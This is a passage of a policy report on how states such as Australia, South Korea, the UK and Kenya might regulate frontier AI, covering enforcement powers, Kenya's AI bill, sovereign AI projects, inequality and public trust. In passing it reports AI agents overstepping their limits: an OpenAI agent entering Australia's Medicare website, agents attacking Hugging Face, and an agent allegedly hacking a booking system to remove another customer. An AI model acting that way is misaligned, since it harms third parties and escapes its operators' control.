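| Law on frontier models | Planned for 2027 | In force, but with a high threshold | None |
| Government testing body | Since early 2026 | Since late 2024 | Since late 2023 |
| Can officials investigate a developer without its consent? | Planned | Yes, if they suspect a violation | No |
| Must a developer report an intrusion by its own agent? | Planned | Not clearly | No |

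South Korea and the United Kingdom would not have been much better placed than Australia was in June. The Korean act covers conduct abroad that affects the country's market or users. An unreleased model that enters a Korean government website during an American test does not obviously affect either, and the ministry would first have to show that the model met the threshold. The British institute might have tested the model if OpenAI had offered it, but would have learned of the intrusion only if the company chose to disclose it.

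Tran (2026) warns in *Who Can Change Course?* that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them. Britain has qualified testers but lacks strong legal powers. A state with Korea's law and Britain's testers could compel access and would know what to look for, but it would still depend on the developer to notice an intrusion during a private test.

Some evidence suggests that legal powers change what companies report. OpenAI told the European AI Office about the Hugging Face attack in July, before the office could impose fines, while Services Australia waited 29 days for notice of the Medicare breach after OpenAI had recorded it. The comparison is imperfect because the Hugging Face attack was much larger and the two incidents came to light in different ways. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* also treats the European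 duty to report as less certain than it looks.

### What these states can bargain with

Australia's planned law relies on developers wanting access to its market. Suppose a developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion earns 2 per cent of it, or $400 million, in Australia. The European maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide revenue would be $600 million, or a year and a half of Australian sales. Repeated fines of that size might drive the developer out of Australia. Its AI agents could still reach Australian websites from abroad, but the regulator would have lost its leverage over the company. A medium-sized state therefore has to keep its demands from costing developers more than its market is worth to them, or make those demands jointly with other states.

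Data centres give Australia more to offer developers. When the breach became public, OpenAI and Anthropic were partners in data-centre projects that would be among the country's largest and still needed government approval, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The government has refused to let developers train on copyrighted work without paying, but it wants them to train models in Australia because it expects this to bring "access and influence". Inspectors could visit a local data centre, and courts could seize property there. Australia still would not have full control, because the chips would probably arrive under American export conditions and the US government could still restrict the models.

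South Korea has an industrial advantage because two of its companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Withholding it would hurt South Korea's own exporters and invite retaliation, so the threat is hard to use, but it gives the US government and the developers a reason to listen to South Korea.

Governments are also customers. Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs has tried a search tool built on an OpenAI model, according to iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs trials AI-enabled search*. A purchasing contract could require the supplier to report any intrusion into government systems by its models, including by models the government has not bought. Such a clause needs no new law and could have applied in June. But it would bind only companies that want the contract, and one department's search tool is worth little to OpenAI.

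Civil liability can work before a new regulator exists. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that the prospect of damages gives companies a reason to test for risks before release. It describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. A customer removed this way would have a clear but tiny loss, and Services Australia would also have struggled to show large damages. Ordinary lawsuits therefore do little to deter intrusions that cause little harm but show that a company has lost control of an agent. A fixed statutory penalty would suit these cases better.

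Acting together would help with nearly all of these problems, because a developer can leave one medium-sized market more easily than several. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the Commons committee wants ministers to use the position to seek cooperation on access to models, incident reports and high-risk releases. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states also negotiate guarantees of continued access, since a government that fears losing a model is less free to regulate its developer.

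The Trump administration may object, having already criticised Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and called the country's online safety plans "censorship". Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, thinks the Australian government either does not expect American retaliation over AI rules or has decided that voters' concerns justify the risk. Kwon told the October hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, but he did not promise to support a regulator that could stop a test. His support for reporting makes that part of the law harder for the administration to attack.

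## Kenya, and inequality between and within countries

Kenya has less to bargain with than Australia, South Korea and the United Kingdom, which each have something that frontier developers want. Kenya has no frontier developer, and Microsoft's AI Economy Institute put AI use there at 8.1 per cent in January 2026, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office*. But Kenyans have helped to build frontier AI. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) that a contractor in Nairobi paid people $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax to label descriptions of violence and abuse. OpenAI used the labels to build a safety filter.

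### A strategy without a law

In March 2025, Kenya launched a national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030. It aims to make the country a leading AI hub with global partnerships, according to EY (2025). But the strategy states that Kenya has no dedicated AI law. EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) explains that Kenya has so far governed AI mostly under the Data Protection Act of 2019.

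Senator Karen Nyamu tried to fill the gap with an Artificial Intelligence Bill, which had its first reading on 2 April 2026. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) describes an AI Commissioner who could inspect premises and systems, demand information, summon witnesses and impose fines. The commissioner would sort AI systems into four levels of risk. The "high" level covers systems used in critical sectors such as health care, farming, finance and employment. Anyone who supplied or deployed such a system would first have to assess its risks, including those to human rights.

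The bill therefore mainly regulates use, the last of the five points of control. The digest mentions no compute threshold and no duties on training. A frontier model would usually come under the law because of how a Kenyan bank or hospital used it.

Orembo (2026), in *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression*, notes that the bill reached the Senate before the ICT ministry had finished consulting on a national AI policy. She objects to the bill's criminal penalties for deepfakes, although she sees why legislators want them before the 2027 general election. An earlier proposal to make AI and robotics businesses register with the government stalled in 2024 after technology experts opposed it.

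In October the Senate's technology committee rejected Nyamu's bill, fearing that heavy fines, criminal liability and continuing paperwork would drive local developers out of the market. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, finds the concern reasonable, because most Kenyan AI companies are start-ups with thin margins that adapt open-source tools. A frontier law could avoid this problem by exempting small firms, as California's does. Nyamu's bill puts its duties on whoever deploys a high-risk system, and in Kenya that is often a small company.

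The committee wants legislation to wait for the national policy, which the government published in draft in July. The Senate had listed the bill for a second reading on 26 November but had not published the outcome by 1 December (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*), so Kenya still had no AI law at the start of December.

The courts may push Kenya's government to act faster on AI. In February, activists asked the High Court to stop the state from deploying AI systems until the court had heard their case. According to Nairobi Leo's *Court Issues Fresh Orders Affecting AI Use in Kenya*, the judge treated the matter as urgent but refused to halt deployment without hearing the government. Nation reports that the petitioners also want the court to make the government publish a draft policy framework. Whitehead gives a High Court deadline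 of 13 May 2027.

### What a Kenyan regulator could afford

Kenya's closest equivalent to an AI regulator is the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, which began work in 2020. In September 2023 it fined a digital lender, a nightclub and a school a total of about 9.4 million shillings for misusing people's contact details or photographs. The office needed no knowledge of frontier models to deal with these ordinary local abuses.

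Its fines are small relative to a frontier developer's revenue. It can fine a company at most 5 million shillings or 1 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is lower. At 129 shillings to the dollar, 5 million shillings is about $39,000, which a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every minute. According to the digest, the maximum fine under the AI bill is also 5 million shillings, along with up to two years in prison. Directors who knew of an offence and failed to act with due diligence could also be guilty. The risk of prosecution would worry a start-up founder in Nairobi more than an executive in San Francisco.

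Woodward and Rogoyski roughly estimate that independent model testing, including training people to do it, would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The digest says the AI Commissioner's money would come from parliament, grants, gifts and donations, but gives no amount. If, for illustration, the office received 500 million shillings a year (about $3.9 million), a $20 million testing programme, near the bottom of the range, would cost about 2.6 billion shillings. That is five times the office's entire budget, which would also have to cover complaint handling, and slightly more than 500 maximum fines would raise.

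Kenya could find $20 million for the programme, which is 0.06 per cent of the government's 2025/26 budget of about 4.3 trillion shillings. The stronger objection is that the money would buy little control. A Kenyan team, like Britain's, would need a developer's consent to examine a closed model before release, and it would have less to offer in return. British and American institutes already publish some results for open-weight models.

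A smaller team would be more useful if it tested the systems Kenyans use, for example by checking whether a diagnostic tool works in Swahili or a lending model rejects applicants unfairly. Foreign institutes have little reason to do that work.

Relying on donations may also make the regulator hesitate to investigate a donor whose grant it needs renewed. The bill does not appear to stop AI companies or foreign governments from donating.

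### Geothermal power and foreign partners

Kenya can offer data-centre builders geothermal steam from the Rift Valley. In May 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion investment package that included a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, with a planned first-phase capacity of 100 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski call Kenya's approach "negotiated interdependence", in which the country supplies energy and a site but still relies on foreign platforms and hardware.

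A full site of that size would be large enough to matter for containment. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts, so 100 megawatts could run roughly 56,000 to 77,000. At 3.5 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, the rate assumed earlier for Nvidia's older chips, they could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in six to eight weeks. The partners planned a cloud service for many customers, so this is an upper limit on training speed, not a forecast. But Kenya would have a frontier-scale computer on its territory, and no official would be required to ask what was being trained on it.

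Kenya would have some authority over the building through planning law, the electricity supply and the courts. The partners would choose the customers, and American export rules would apply to the chips. The partners could also leave. Microsoft's closure of its Africa Development Centre in Nairobi in October 2026 shows how quickly a foreign company can change its plans for a country, though it is not firm evidence of what will happen at Olkaria.

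### Ninety per cent in two countries

The United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. GPUs are the processors that most developers use for AI, and a cluster is a group of them working together. The two shares total 90 per cent, which is also the figure other writers quote for the two countries' share of frontier computing power. About 190 other countries shared the remaining tenth. These figures are more than a year old, and construction elsewhere may have changed them since.

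Many governments have responded with "sovereign AI", which usually means public investment in a country's own computers, models or data. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a tracker from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts 184 such projects outside the United States and China as of June 2026. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), the projects cover 67 countries, up from 16 governments in 2023, but 40 per cent of the countries have only one.

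The money is far more concentrated than the projects. The ten largest spenders account for about 90 per cent of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. These totals mix early announcements with money already spent, so they show governments' ambition better than their capacity.

Foreign suppliers, mostly American, also remain essential. More than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and about half of all projects have an American one. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a national data centre shifts a country's dependence from American cloud companies to American hardware. However, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent after April.

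Ghana and South Africa started the first computing projects that CNAS has recorded in sub-Saharan Africa. The South African project, at the University of Cape Town, has a grant of about $4.2 million and is intended to serve 300 researchers by its third year. A cloud project in Abu Dhabi has a budget of $3.54 billion, more than 800 times as much.

### What money buys in the Gulf and India

The UAE has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has its own open-weight models, Falcon, and an agreement with Washington for a campus of up to five gigawatts. In return it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Saudi Arabia plans to spend more than $100 billion through a state-backed company, HUMAIN, on similar terms. The Gulf states can buy a much better position than Kenya's, but they still cannot set the rules for the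 chips they depend on.

India has spread its effort more widely. Its 11 projects are the most that CNAS records for any country, and it is one of the few with working programmes for computing, models and data. The Sarvam models, trained on Indian languages, are already used in health and education. They do not compete with frontier models, but these uses do not require them to. Foreign capital and chips still matter in India too, and the UAE is financing an Indian supercomputer.

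For a state starting with almost nothing, Woodward and Rogoyski separate what it can reasonably buy from what it cannot.

| Capability | Indicative cost |
|---|---|
| Legal control over data, with powers to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly for lawyers and institutions |
| An open-weight model adapted to national languages | Less than $10 million per model |
| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
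| Computers under national control, to run models for government and vital services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| A cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual scale for frontier work | $3 billion to $5 billion |

The cluster alone would cost 9 to 15 per cent of the Kenyan government's annual budget. It would also lose value quickly as better chips appeared.

The cheaper options can be worthwhile even when the models are weak. About two-thirds of the national models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion weights, less than a fortieth of Kimi K3's total. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted one of them, Apertus, to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model translates them better than one of Meta's models.

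### How gaps between states weaken containment

Bremmer and Suleyman's warning about the worst-governed country hardly applies to AI training in Kenya at present, because Kenya has no dangerous model to leak. Its weak governance would matter more if it housed large numbers of chips, or if attackers worked from its territory or broke into its networks.

Enforcement is the most direct problem. The American limits on renting chips abroad rely on data centres to check their own customers. A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny therefore has a reason to rent chips in countries where no local inspector checks what the data centres report.

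Poorly defended networks create a different danger. Woodward and Rogoyski describe organisations that run old systems, face attackers with better AI and cannot afford AI defences of their own. Ransomware forced Costa Rica to declare a national emergency in 2022, before criminals had today's models. Intruders can also use hijacked machines in one country to attack targets in another, so wealthy states have a selfish interest in the security of Kenyan servers.

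Competition for investment discourages strict rules. Several countries can offer land and cheap power, so a company can use one country's offer to seek better terms from another. Segal adds that technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over regulation or tax. There is no evidence that this has happened to Kenya, or that Nyamu's bill cost it any investment. The Senate committee was worried about local developers. But a ministry that wants a billion-dollar data centre will not want to risk losing it over strict rules.

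Resentment of foreign rules is harder to measure. TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) says Kenya's bill borrowed heavily from the European AI Act. Some Kenyan policy specialists had already criticised the national strategy as premature and too influenced by Europe, according to Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*. American rules can give stronger grounds for complaint. The diffusion framework of January 2025 would have capped Kenya's imports of advanced chips, although Kenya had no part in writing it. However, the Senate committee appears to have rejected the bill more because of cost than because of foreign influence. Rules copied from the EU may fail in Kenya simply because they assume that companies have legal departments.

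Poorer states also have the most to lose from limits on open-weight models, so they have a strong reason to oppose those limits. Uganda and Egypt, for example, have national projects that use Alibaba's Qwen models.

### Inequality within countries

Suleyman thinks entrenched inequality also leaves governments less able to control technology. He argues that people who feel left out stop accepting the state's authority, which makes it harder for the state to tax, legislate and enforce laws.

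Recent events in Kenya fit this account. In June 2024 young people protested against a finance bill that would have raised about 346 billion shillings, and dozens of people died. President William Ruto withdrew the bill after protesters broke into parliament. The lost revenue was about 130 times the annual cost of the testing programme above. But the protesters also complained of corruption and wasteful spending, so the episode does not prove that the gap between rich and poor caused the protests.

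Research partly supports the argument. *Economic Inequality and Democratic Political Engagement* (Frederick Solt, 2008) compared rich democracies and found that where incomes were more unequal, everyone but the richest took less interest in politics and voted less. That would harm the popular movements that Suleyman's ninth step depends on. But *Misperceiving Inequality* (Vladimir Gimpelson and Daniel Treisman, 2018) found that people in many countries have little idea how unequal their society is. Tension between rich and poor rose with perceived inequality but had little connection with actual inequality.

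Survey evidence from African countries suggests that governments can earn acceptance without first closing the income gap. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Margaret Levi, Audrey Sacks and Tom Tyler, 2009) used the Afrobarometer opinion surveys and found that people were more willing to defer to the police, courts and tax authorities when they thought the government competent and its procedures fair. The two developer states, the United States and China, are also a problem for Suleyman's claim. Both are more unequal than Denmark, yet no other governments have as much power over frontier AI. Inequality may make a state's decisions less legitimate without making the state weak.

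AI could also change inequality. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to compare workers within the same firms, which removed the effect of each firm's general fortunes. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Overhiring by technology firms during the pandemic and rising interest rates may explain part of the decline.

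In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, to official records. They ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 1 per cent. The two results are compatible, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay of existing staff. The Danish data also end in 2024, when AI systems could do much less than they can now.

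There is evidence that AI narrows some gaps. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,179 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent among novices. This is encouraging for a country such as Kenya that wants more outsourced work, but a later system that handles the work alone would remove the jobs in which novices learn.

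Nyamu has warned that AI could replace Kenyan jobs. Her bill would require providers to assess the effect on workers and help retrain them, and would make it an offence to skip the assessment. This would be difficult to enforce when a foreign client replaces a Nairobi call centre with an AI service, because the client makes that decision outside Kenya. Risper Onyango, a data protection specialist quoted in The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill explained*, criticised the bill for penalising companies without helping anyone to innovate.

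These findings support a weaker version of Suleyman's claim, that inequality hampers regulation when people blame the state for it or think officials serve the rich. The evidence on young workers gives governments a reason to prepare for that reaction, but it does not yet show that AI has weakened any state's ability to make companies obey.

### Governing use at home

A poor state can argue that policing frontier AI is someone else's responsibility. AI affects its citizens as borrowers, patients, workers and voters, and courts can protect them in those roles without knowing how a model was trained.

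Kenya has already done this with Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman that gave people cryptocurrency in return for scans of their eyes. In May 2025 the High Court ordered the Worldcoin Foundation to permanently delete the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans. According to allAfrica's *Kenya*, the judge found that the company had not carried out a proper privacy risk assessment and that consent obtained by offering cryptocurrency was invalid. The judge also quashed the approvals the company had been working under. The Katiba Institute, a campaign group, brought the case, so a capable civil society and an independent court made up for some of the regulator's limits.

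Foreign companies cannot always avoid local lawsuits by arguing that they are based elsewhere. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that content moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, although Meta argued that it did not operate there.

Much of the protection against AI-assisted attacks is also local. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the campaigns seen so far exploited familiar faults, such as default passwords and outdated software. They say any organisation can practise containment, in the engineering sense, on its own systems without owning a frontier model. A Kenyan ministry can limit what an AI agent may open, log what it does and require a person to approve payments. These steps cost far less than a national testing institute and would protect the ministry from several kinds of failure, whoever built the model.

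The reply works less well for harm that starts abroad. If an OpenAI agent entered a Kenyan government website, as one did in Australia, officials would probably learn of it only if the company told them. No Kenyan law on AI would require OpenAI to do so, and its executives would be very unlikely to fly to Nairobi to apologise. Kenya's position would also change if Olkaria filled with advanced chips, because Kenya would be responsible for a place where someone could train a frontier model.

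## Declining public trust

Besides inequality, Suleyman names declining trust as a reason governments will struggle to contain AI. A government needs voters' consent to create new powers over companies. To use those powers, it needs people to report what they know and follow its instructions. On this view, a distrusted government can neither pass the rules containment requires nor enforce them.

Trust in the government can differ from trust in its AI rules or in AI companies. A voter may think officials are honest but doubt that they understand AI. Another may distrust the government but still want it to restrain AI companies, because she trusts the companies even less.

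### Where trust in government is falling

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has surveyed trust three times since 2021. In late 2025 it asked people in 33 member countries to rate their trust in their national government from 0 to 10. According to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), 40 per cent answered 6 or more and 43 per cent answered 4 or less.

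Trust in government is low, but it is not clearly falling. In the 18 countries with data from all three rounds, the share of people who trusted their government was 43.2 per cent in 2021, 40.8 per cent in 2023 and 42.7 per cent in 2025. Trust rose in some countries and fell in others.

| Country | 2021 to 2023 | 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Rose | Rose a little more |
| South Korea | Fell sharply | Rose above its 2021 level |
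| United Kingdom | Fell sharply | Returned to within 2 points of its 2021 level |
| France | Rose slightly | Fell by more than it had risen |
| Netherlands | Fell | Fell by the same amount |

Most of the national surveys used online samples that were not random, so a change of a point or two means little.

The United States did not take part. An American non-profit asked Americans the same question, and only 27 per cent said they trusted the federal government. Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* calculates that this would place the United States 31st out of 39 countries.

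Lost trust can take a long time to return. In Greece, more than half the public trusted the government in 2004, but only 7 per cent did in 2012, at the worst point of the economic crisis. Unemployment has since fallen a long way and public services have become faster, but the OECD finds that trust has lagged behind. A government in that position cannot expect to regain the public's trust in the few months between one generation of AI models and the next.

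### Trust in AI rules and in AI companies

The OECD also asked people how likely their government was to regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately, "to help businesses and citizens use them responsibly". Forty-two per cent thought it likely, about the same as in 2023. Because the question is about helping people use AI, the answers are weak evidence of whether they expect the government to stop a dangerous model.

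In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 55 per cent of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 32 per cent did not (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). The share who did ranged from 89 per cent in India to 22 per cent in Greece. Some of these answers probably reflect feelings about the government more than knowledge of AI. In Kenya, for example, only 12 per cent of people had heard or read a lot about AI, according to IT-Online.

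Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that a median of 53 per cent of people trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. The two states with the most power over frontier AI are therefore less trusted abroad than the EU, which makes it harder for other governments to justify relying on them.

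Pew also surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In a CNN poll published the same day in June, 69 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies only a little or not at all to do what was best for their users, according to Good Morning America.

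Party loyalty explains part of the American distrust. In 2024, under President Biden, 54 per cent of Democrats doubted the government's ability to regulate AI. By 2026, under President Trump, 74 per cent did, and Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that they had overtaken Republicans as the more sceptical party. Poushter and colleagues found that supporters of the governing party were more trusting in most of the countries they studied. This kind of distrust can reverse after an election, unlike the long decline in trust in Greece.

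### Wanting rules from a government one distrusts

Most Americans want more AI regulation, which suggests that distrust has not made them reject new government powers. In October 2026, 66 per cent favoured more regulation and 12 per cent favoured less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025 and stood at 61 per cent among Republicans.

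If 67 per cent of Americans doubt the government's ability to regulate AI and 66 per cent want more regulation, at least 33 per cent must hold both views, because the two shares add up to 133 per cent. This is only a rough minimum because the surveys took place eight months apart.

*Regulation and Distrust*, a 2010 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan and colleagues, found, across many countries, that people in less trusting societies wanted more regulation, even where they knew that officials were corrupt. If people expect companies to cheat them, a corrupt inspector may still seem better than none. The paper also argues that heavy regulation discourages trust, so a country can remain stuck with both distrust and extensive rules.

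American voters give similar reasons. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) surveyed 1,000 likely voters in Georgia by telephone in October. Nearly 70 per cent thought the government should do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. One of them, a nurse who uses AI at work, said that self-regulated companies mostly follow their own interests.

Distrust of companies may not have caused the rise in support for regulation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between the two Navigator surveys, so people may instead have become more afraid of AI. But the poll results are still evidence against the claim that distrust prevents governments from getting new powers.

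Party majorities, lobbying and recent incidents may matter more than the average level of trust in determining whether a country passes AI laws. South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, about three weeks after the president declared martial law and less than two weeks after parliament impeached him. Australia still had no law on frontier models when an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare website, even though most Australians trusted the government and trust was rising.

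### Warnings, secrets and reversals

Distrust may do more damage after a law has passed. *Public Health and Public Trust*, a 2017 paper by Robert Blair, Benjamin Morse and Lily Tsai, reports a survey of residents of Monrovia, Liberia's capital, during the Ebola epidemic of 2014–15. People who distrusted the government were much less likely to take precautions at home or obey its limits on social contact. They understood the disease as well as other respondents did, so ignorance does not explain the difference. The finding is a correlation, so distrust may not be the cause.

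Public distrust threatens controls on chips or training less than it threatens efforts to contain an epidemic, because these controls mainly require a few companies to obey, not millions of people to change their behaviour. Distrust matters more when an AI model finds a flaw in common software and the authorities ask everyone to install an update. If the flaw is in a million computers and a fifth of their owners ignore the warning, attackers still have 200,000 targets.

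Governments also depend on companies and their employees for information, so it matters whether companies trust officials, which opinion polls do not measure. Anthropic says it cooperated with the US government over Fable 5, but it still received the June emergency order. Another developer could reasonably conclude that sharing test results voluntarily is risky, which gives a government good reason to make disclosure compulsory.

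Distrust between parties can also make rules short-lived. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The federal office that tests frontier models has been renamed twice since it was founded as the AI Safety Institute, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). A company that expects the next president to cancel a rule has less reason to spend money complying with it.

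Distrust is only one possible cause of these reversals. The parties also disagree about how much regulation the economy can bear, and Suleyman lists polarised politics as a separate problem. A statute is harder to reverse than an executive order, so the lack of a federal AI law makes American AI policy easier for each new administration to undo.

### The American elections of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, American voters gave the Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. By 1 December, the party had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. It had also taken six governorships from the Republicans, for a total of 30.

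AI became an election issue in both parties, partly because of local opposition to data centres. Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centres between January and early September, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

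This is weaker evidence of a mandate for AI regulation than it looks. The NBC result combines AI with data centres, so it groups voters worried about electricity bills with those worried about agents escaping from a laboratory. Voters can also call many issues important without basing their vote on them. CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on President Trump and stresses the cost of living. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue.

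Many Americans seem to want one institution they distrust to control others. *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that voters in the AP poll overwhelmingly disapproved of Congress, yet most wanted it to do more to check the president. CBS News found that just over half of voters had an unfavourable view of the Democrats. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23 per cent preferred the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans.

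The new Democratic majority has promised to investigate AI companies, chip exports and the government's ties with the industry before it turns to legislation. Congressional committees can demand documents and summon executives without the president's signature, so these investigations could give the public information that companies have so far disclosed only voluntarily.

Plans for legislation are less settled. WilmerHale expects bills on frontier safety, incident reporting and "kill switch" requirements, and thinks Congress is unlikely to pass a broad override of US state laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, won a seat in the House and may try to bring the law's ideas to Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would reduce their authority. A separate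 bipartisan group of more than two dozen House members plans to help investigate the causes of AI failures.

Some newly elected state attorneys general have made more specific promises. Nathan Johnson of Texas promised to spend 30 days looking for gaps in how the state's consumer, competition and employment laws cover AI. Eli Savit of Michigan promised rules within 100 days on misuses of AI such as deceptive marketing and prices based on personal data. These measures could show voters that AI rules benefit them, but they regulate the use of AI and would do little to contain a frontier model.

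### High reported trust in China

In surveys, China appears to have the public support that Suleyman thinks governments lack. In the *2025 Edelman Trust Barometer*, from the public-relations firm Edelman, more than 80 per cent of Chinese respondents said they trusted their government. In a five-country Edelman survey later that year, 87 per cent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent of Americans.

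People may give a safe answer, however, if they fear that the authorities could identify them. Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment:

1. They divide respondents at random into two groups.
2. The first group sees a list of harmless statements, and each person reports only how many are true for them.
3. The second group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as one expressing support for the government.
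4. The difference between the two groups' average answers gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, for example, about 60 per cent agree.

Usually, nobody can tell how any one person answered the sensitive part, but the estimate is less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and typical variation in the answers, its margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with about 2 points if the researchers had asked all 2,000 people directly.

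In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments to measure support for the Chinese Communist Party. More than 90 per cent of respondents expressed support when asked directly, but the list experiments put support between 50 and 70 per cent. The true figure could be even lower, because some people may not trust the list method either. The result still suggests that much of the support is real, although people form their opinions under heavy censorship.

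China can pass strict AI rules without knowing how popular they are. Its larger problem may be whether officials learn about dangers in time. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about what turned out to be the COVID-19 virus. An engineer who finds a dangerous capability in a Chinese model may hesitate to report it, particularly if the government has praised the company. Surveys that find high public trust don't measure whether such warnings would reach officials promptly.

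### Audits, incident reports and citizens' assemblies

Navigator Research found that Americans most trusted independent experts from outside government and the industry to regulate AI. But experts' independence depends heavily on who chooses and pays them, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported false readings just below the legal limit.

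For half of the 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment does not show that the public noticed or trusted the government more, but it exposes a weakness in the White House Accord, which has no common, government-appointed auditor.

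Incident reporting has a useful precedent in aviation. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report hazards, including their own mistakes. Many feared punishment by the agency that licensed them, so in 1976 the FAA handed report collection to NASA, which removes names and other identifying details. Pilots who promptly report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. NASA has since received about two million reports.

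A similar body could collect reports of near misses from AI laboratories, while a regulator kept the power to punish serious harm and concealment. However, the aviation system handles many small errors by many people, whereas there are only a few frontier laboratories, so removing a company's name would hardly disguise a major incident at one of them. Disclosure may also lower trust in AI companies at first, justifiably so if it reveals real failures that had been secret.

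Participation is another possible remedy. Suleyman wants public input at every level of his programme. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in an essay in the IMF's magazine that governing AI requires the voices of ordinary citizens as well as experts, although she acknowledges that most experiments in citizen participation have been local and small. The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) reports that only 31 per cent of people in the OECD survey thought the political system gave people like them a say, and that those who did were much more likely to trust the government. This is a correlation, and people who already trust a government may be more inclined to think it listens.

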